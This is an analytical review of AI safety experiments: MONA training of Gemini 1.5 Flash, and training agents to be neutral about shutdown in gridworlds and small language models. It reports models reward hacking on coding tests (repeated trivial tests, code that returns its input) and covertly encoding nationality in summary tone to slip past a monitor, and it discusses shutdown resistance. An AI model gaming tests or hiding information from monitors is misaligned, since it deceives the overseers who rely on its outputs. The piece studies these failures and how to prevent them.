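The language-model experiments differ from the gridworld. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, with a policy-gradient method on episodes of only two steps. No planner can enumerate every text the model might write.

In one task, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then code that has to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Over ten seeds, MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on tests the model hadn't written.

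The other task allows something closer to a comparison with an optimum. The model summarises a loan application, and then has to accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicts the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, so the best average score without nationality is

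$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4$$

An agent that secretly includes nationality in the summary can score 1. Ordinary training raised the score above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. MONA agents stayed at roughly 0.4.

A score above 0.4 suggests that the agent used nationality. To confirm this, the experimenters changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not. The ordinary agents had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily or more hopefully depending on the applicant's nationality. The experiment used five seeds per method, which is plenty for a contrast this clear but would leave an upper bound of 45% on how often MONA training fails.

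In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally created a reward control by reversing the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned reward. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it openly and still encoded it in the tone. By the logic of the swap between O and B, the penalty can't be what kept nationality out of the wording. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and so rarely tried mentioning it. Without the mistake, a reader could easily have concluded that the monitor had taught the model to hide what it was doing.

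They also brought the incentive back on purpose. Instead of asking an overseer how good a summary looked, they gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide, and used the result as approval. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but it quickly learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Together with the original result, this is good evidence that both the short horizon and the source of the approval matter.

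An appendix describes a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Both could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Agents given ordinary training tried this and earned more, but they still settled into bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Lack of exploration can't fully explain the failure, because the agents had found the better arrangement. Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning set-up, in which both agents keep changing and episodes are long. It is also unclear whether cooperating was optimal for either agent alone, since that depends on how the other responds. Placing the result in the four-way table would require a planner to solve the game for both agents.

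### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

MONA removes an incentive by shortening the agent's horizon. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) instead add an incentive to be indifferent about when shutdown comes. They want an agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it and lacks a preference between two options if it picks between them at random.

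Their agents collect coins in small gridworlds. In the main one, an episode ends after four steps, but entering a certain square presses a button that adds four more. The best coin, worth 3, is reachable only in the longer episode, and the best coin in the shorter one is worth 2. Two measures describe a policy:

- Usefulness is the expected value of the coins the agent collects, as a fraction of the most it could have collected in an episode of the length it chose.
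- Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. If it chooses the longer episode with probability $p$, neutrality is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always makes the same choice.

Thornley and colleagues reward variety by having the agent play the same gridworld many times in a row without any memory of earlier rounds. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

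$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the current length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect at this length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. An agent that can't remember its past choices can vary the length only by choosing at random.

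They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with the plain value of the coins, using a tabular version of REINFORCE. The agents trained on coin value pressed the button nearly every time and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The agents trained with this reward scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. With two lengths, a neutrality of 0.99 corresponds to a split of roughly 46 to 54 between them.

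Eight further gridworlds provide some controls. In one, an agent can get the best coin only if it doesn't press the button, and the plain agents consistently avoided pressing it. So they had been following the coins and had no general tendency to prolong the episode. This test resembles the reward swap, though the layouts differ in other ways too. In another gridworld, the best coin is far away and hard to find. Neither kind of agent learned to collect it, so both fell well short of full usefulness, but the agents trained for neutrality still divided their choices between the two episode lengths.

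### Checking the theorem against the agents

Thornley and colleagues also state a theorem that any policy maximising the expected total reward over two or more rounds has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality. The usefulness claim is straightforward, since collecting more coins raises the reward at every length. The neutrality claim is easy to check exactly, and it is false for some settings, including those of their main experiment.

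Take an agent that always collects the best coins for the length it has chosen, and chooses the longer one with probability $p$. With two lengths and $N$ rounds, its expected total is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \lambda^{-n/2}\Big[p\,\big(1-(1-\lambda)p\big)^n + (1-p)\,\big(1-(1-\lambda)(1-p)\big)^n\Big]$$

where $n$ counts the rounds already played. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the totals are:

| Split between the two lengths | 32 rounds | 64 rounds |
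|---|---|---|
| 0 : 100 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| 32 : 68 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| 40 : 60 | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| 50 : 50 | 32.7 | 66.9 |

An even split is best for 32 rounds, but for 64 rounds, the number in the main experiment, an uneven split earns about 1% more. The reward for a neglected length grows over the rounds and can exceed 27 by the last one, so the agent gains by neglecting one length somewhat and collecting large rewards when it comes up. The proof evens out the agent's probabilities one round at a time and wrongly assumes that this can't lower the expected reward in later rounds. An uneven history raises the reward for the neglected length by more than it lowers the reward for the other, so evening out the probabilities lowers the expected reward in later rounds.

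This is only a minor problem for the training method. Always choosing the same length still loses most of the reward, and the trained agents came close to an even split. They were more neutral than the policy with the highest total, which has a neutrality of about 0.90. The algorithm probably credited each round's reward only to that round's choices, which would explain this result. Agents trained that way don't account for how a choice affects later rounds, and whichever length they have chosen more often earns less reward, so they move towards 50 to 50. The agents therefore became nearly neutral, as their designers wanted, apparently without maximising the quantity in the theorem.

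The size of the loss also helps explain where training failed. Thornley and colleagues tried 40 combinations of $\lambda$ and the number of rounds, with eight agents each, and found low neutrality when $\lambda$ was high and the rounds were few. At $\lambda = 0.99$ with eight rounds, an even split is optimal, but an agent that always makes the same choice loses less than 2% of the reward. A planner that output only the optimal policy would not distinguish this case from one where the loss is over 70%.

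### New gridworlds and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with PPO and A2C on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They used 32 rounds and $\lambda = 0.9$, a setting at which an even split maximises the total. On the test set, the PPO agents scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality, and the A2C agents scored 0.75 and 0.77.

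An average neutrality of 0.75 could mean that the agents split their choices about 21 to 79 in every gridworld, or that they were perfectly neutral in three-quarters of the gridworlds and completely predictable in the rest. The average can't distinguish these cases, and the difference would matter to anyone hoping to rely on the method. The test set is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 200 gridworlds are 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions each.

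Cullen and colleagues report that their agents were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than agents trained on the plain value of the coins. They suggest that choosing at random reduces overfitting, but the gain could also come from how usefulness is measured. Usefulness compares an agent with the best it could have done at its chosen length, and longer episodes may be harder to play well. An agent that often chooses the shorter episode could then score higher without playing better at either length. Reporting usefulness separately for each length would show whether this explains the gain.

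They also fine-tuned two small open language models, which the summary post *Towards Shutdownable Agents* identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The headline scores were 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality, which is equivalent to a split of about 38 to 62. This task was easier because the model doesn't have to find a route. The prompt describes a gridworld in words, explains which coin is within reach with and without the button, and offers five courses of action. The researcher can identify the two best answers by reading the options.

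*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the agents' usefulness and neutrality in gridworlds as near-optimal. This description is fair for the tabular agents and for the language models' multiple-choice version, but generous for PPO and A2C in new gridworlds.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between lasting for different lengths of time may press a shutdown-delay button half the time in a small environment, but would not resist shutdown in a real one. Real environments are uncertain, so the agent there chooses between probabilities of lasting for different lengths of time. They argue that it would not give up anything to shift those probabilities, and resisting shutdown nearly always means giving something up.

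The gridworld results measure how an agent chooses between definite lengths, not what it would give up to change its chances, so they don't test this argument. Thornley and colleagues plan to use gridworlds where the button works only some of the time. If pressing it also meant giving up a coin, a planner could compute how much an ordinary reward maximiser should be willing to give up for the extra time. The prediction would be that a neutral agent gives up nothing.
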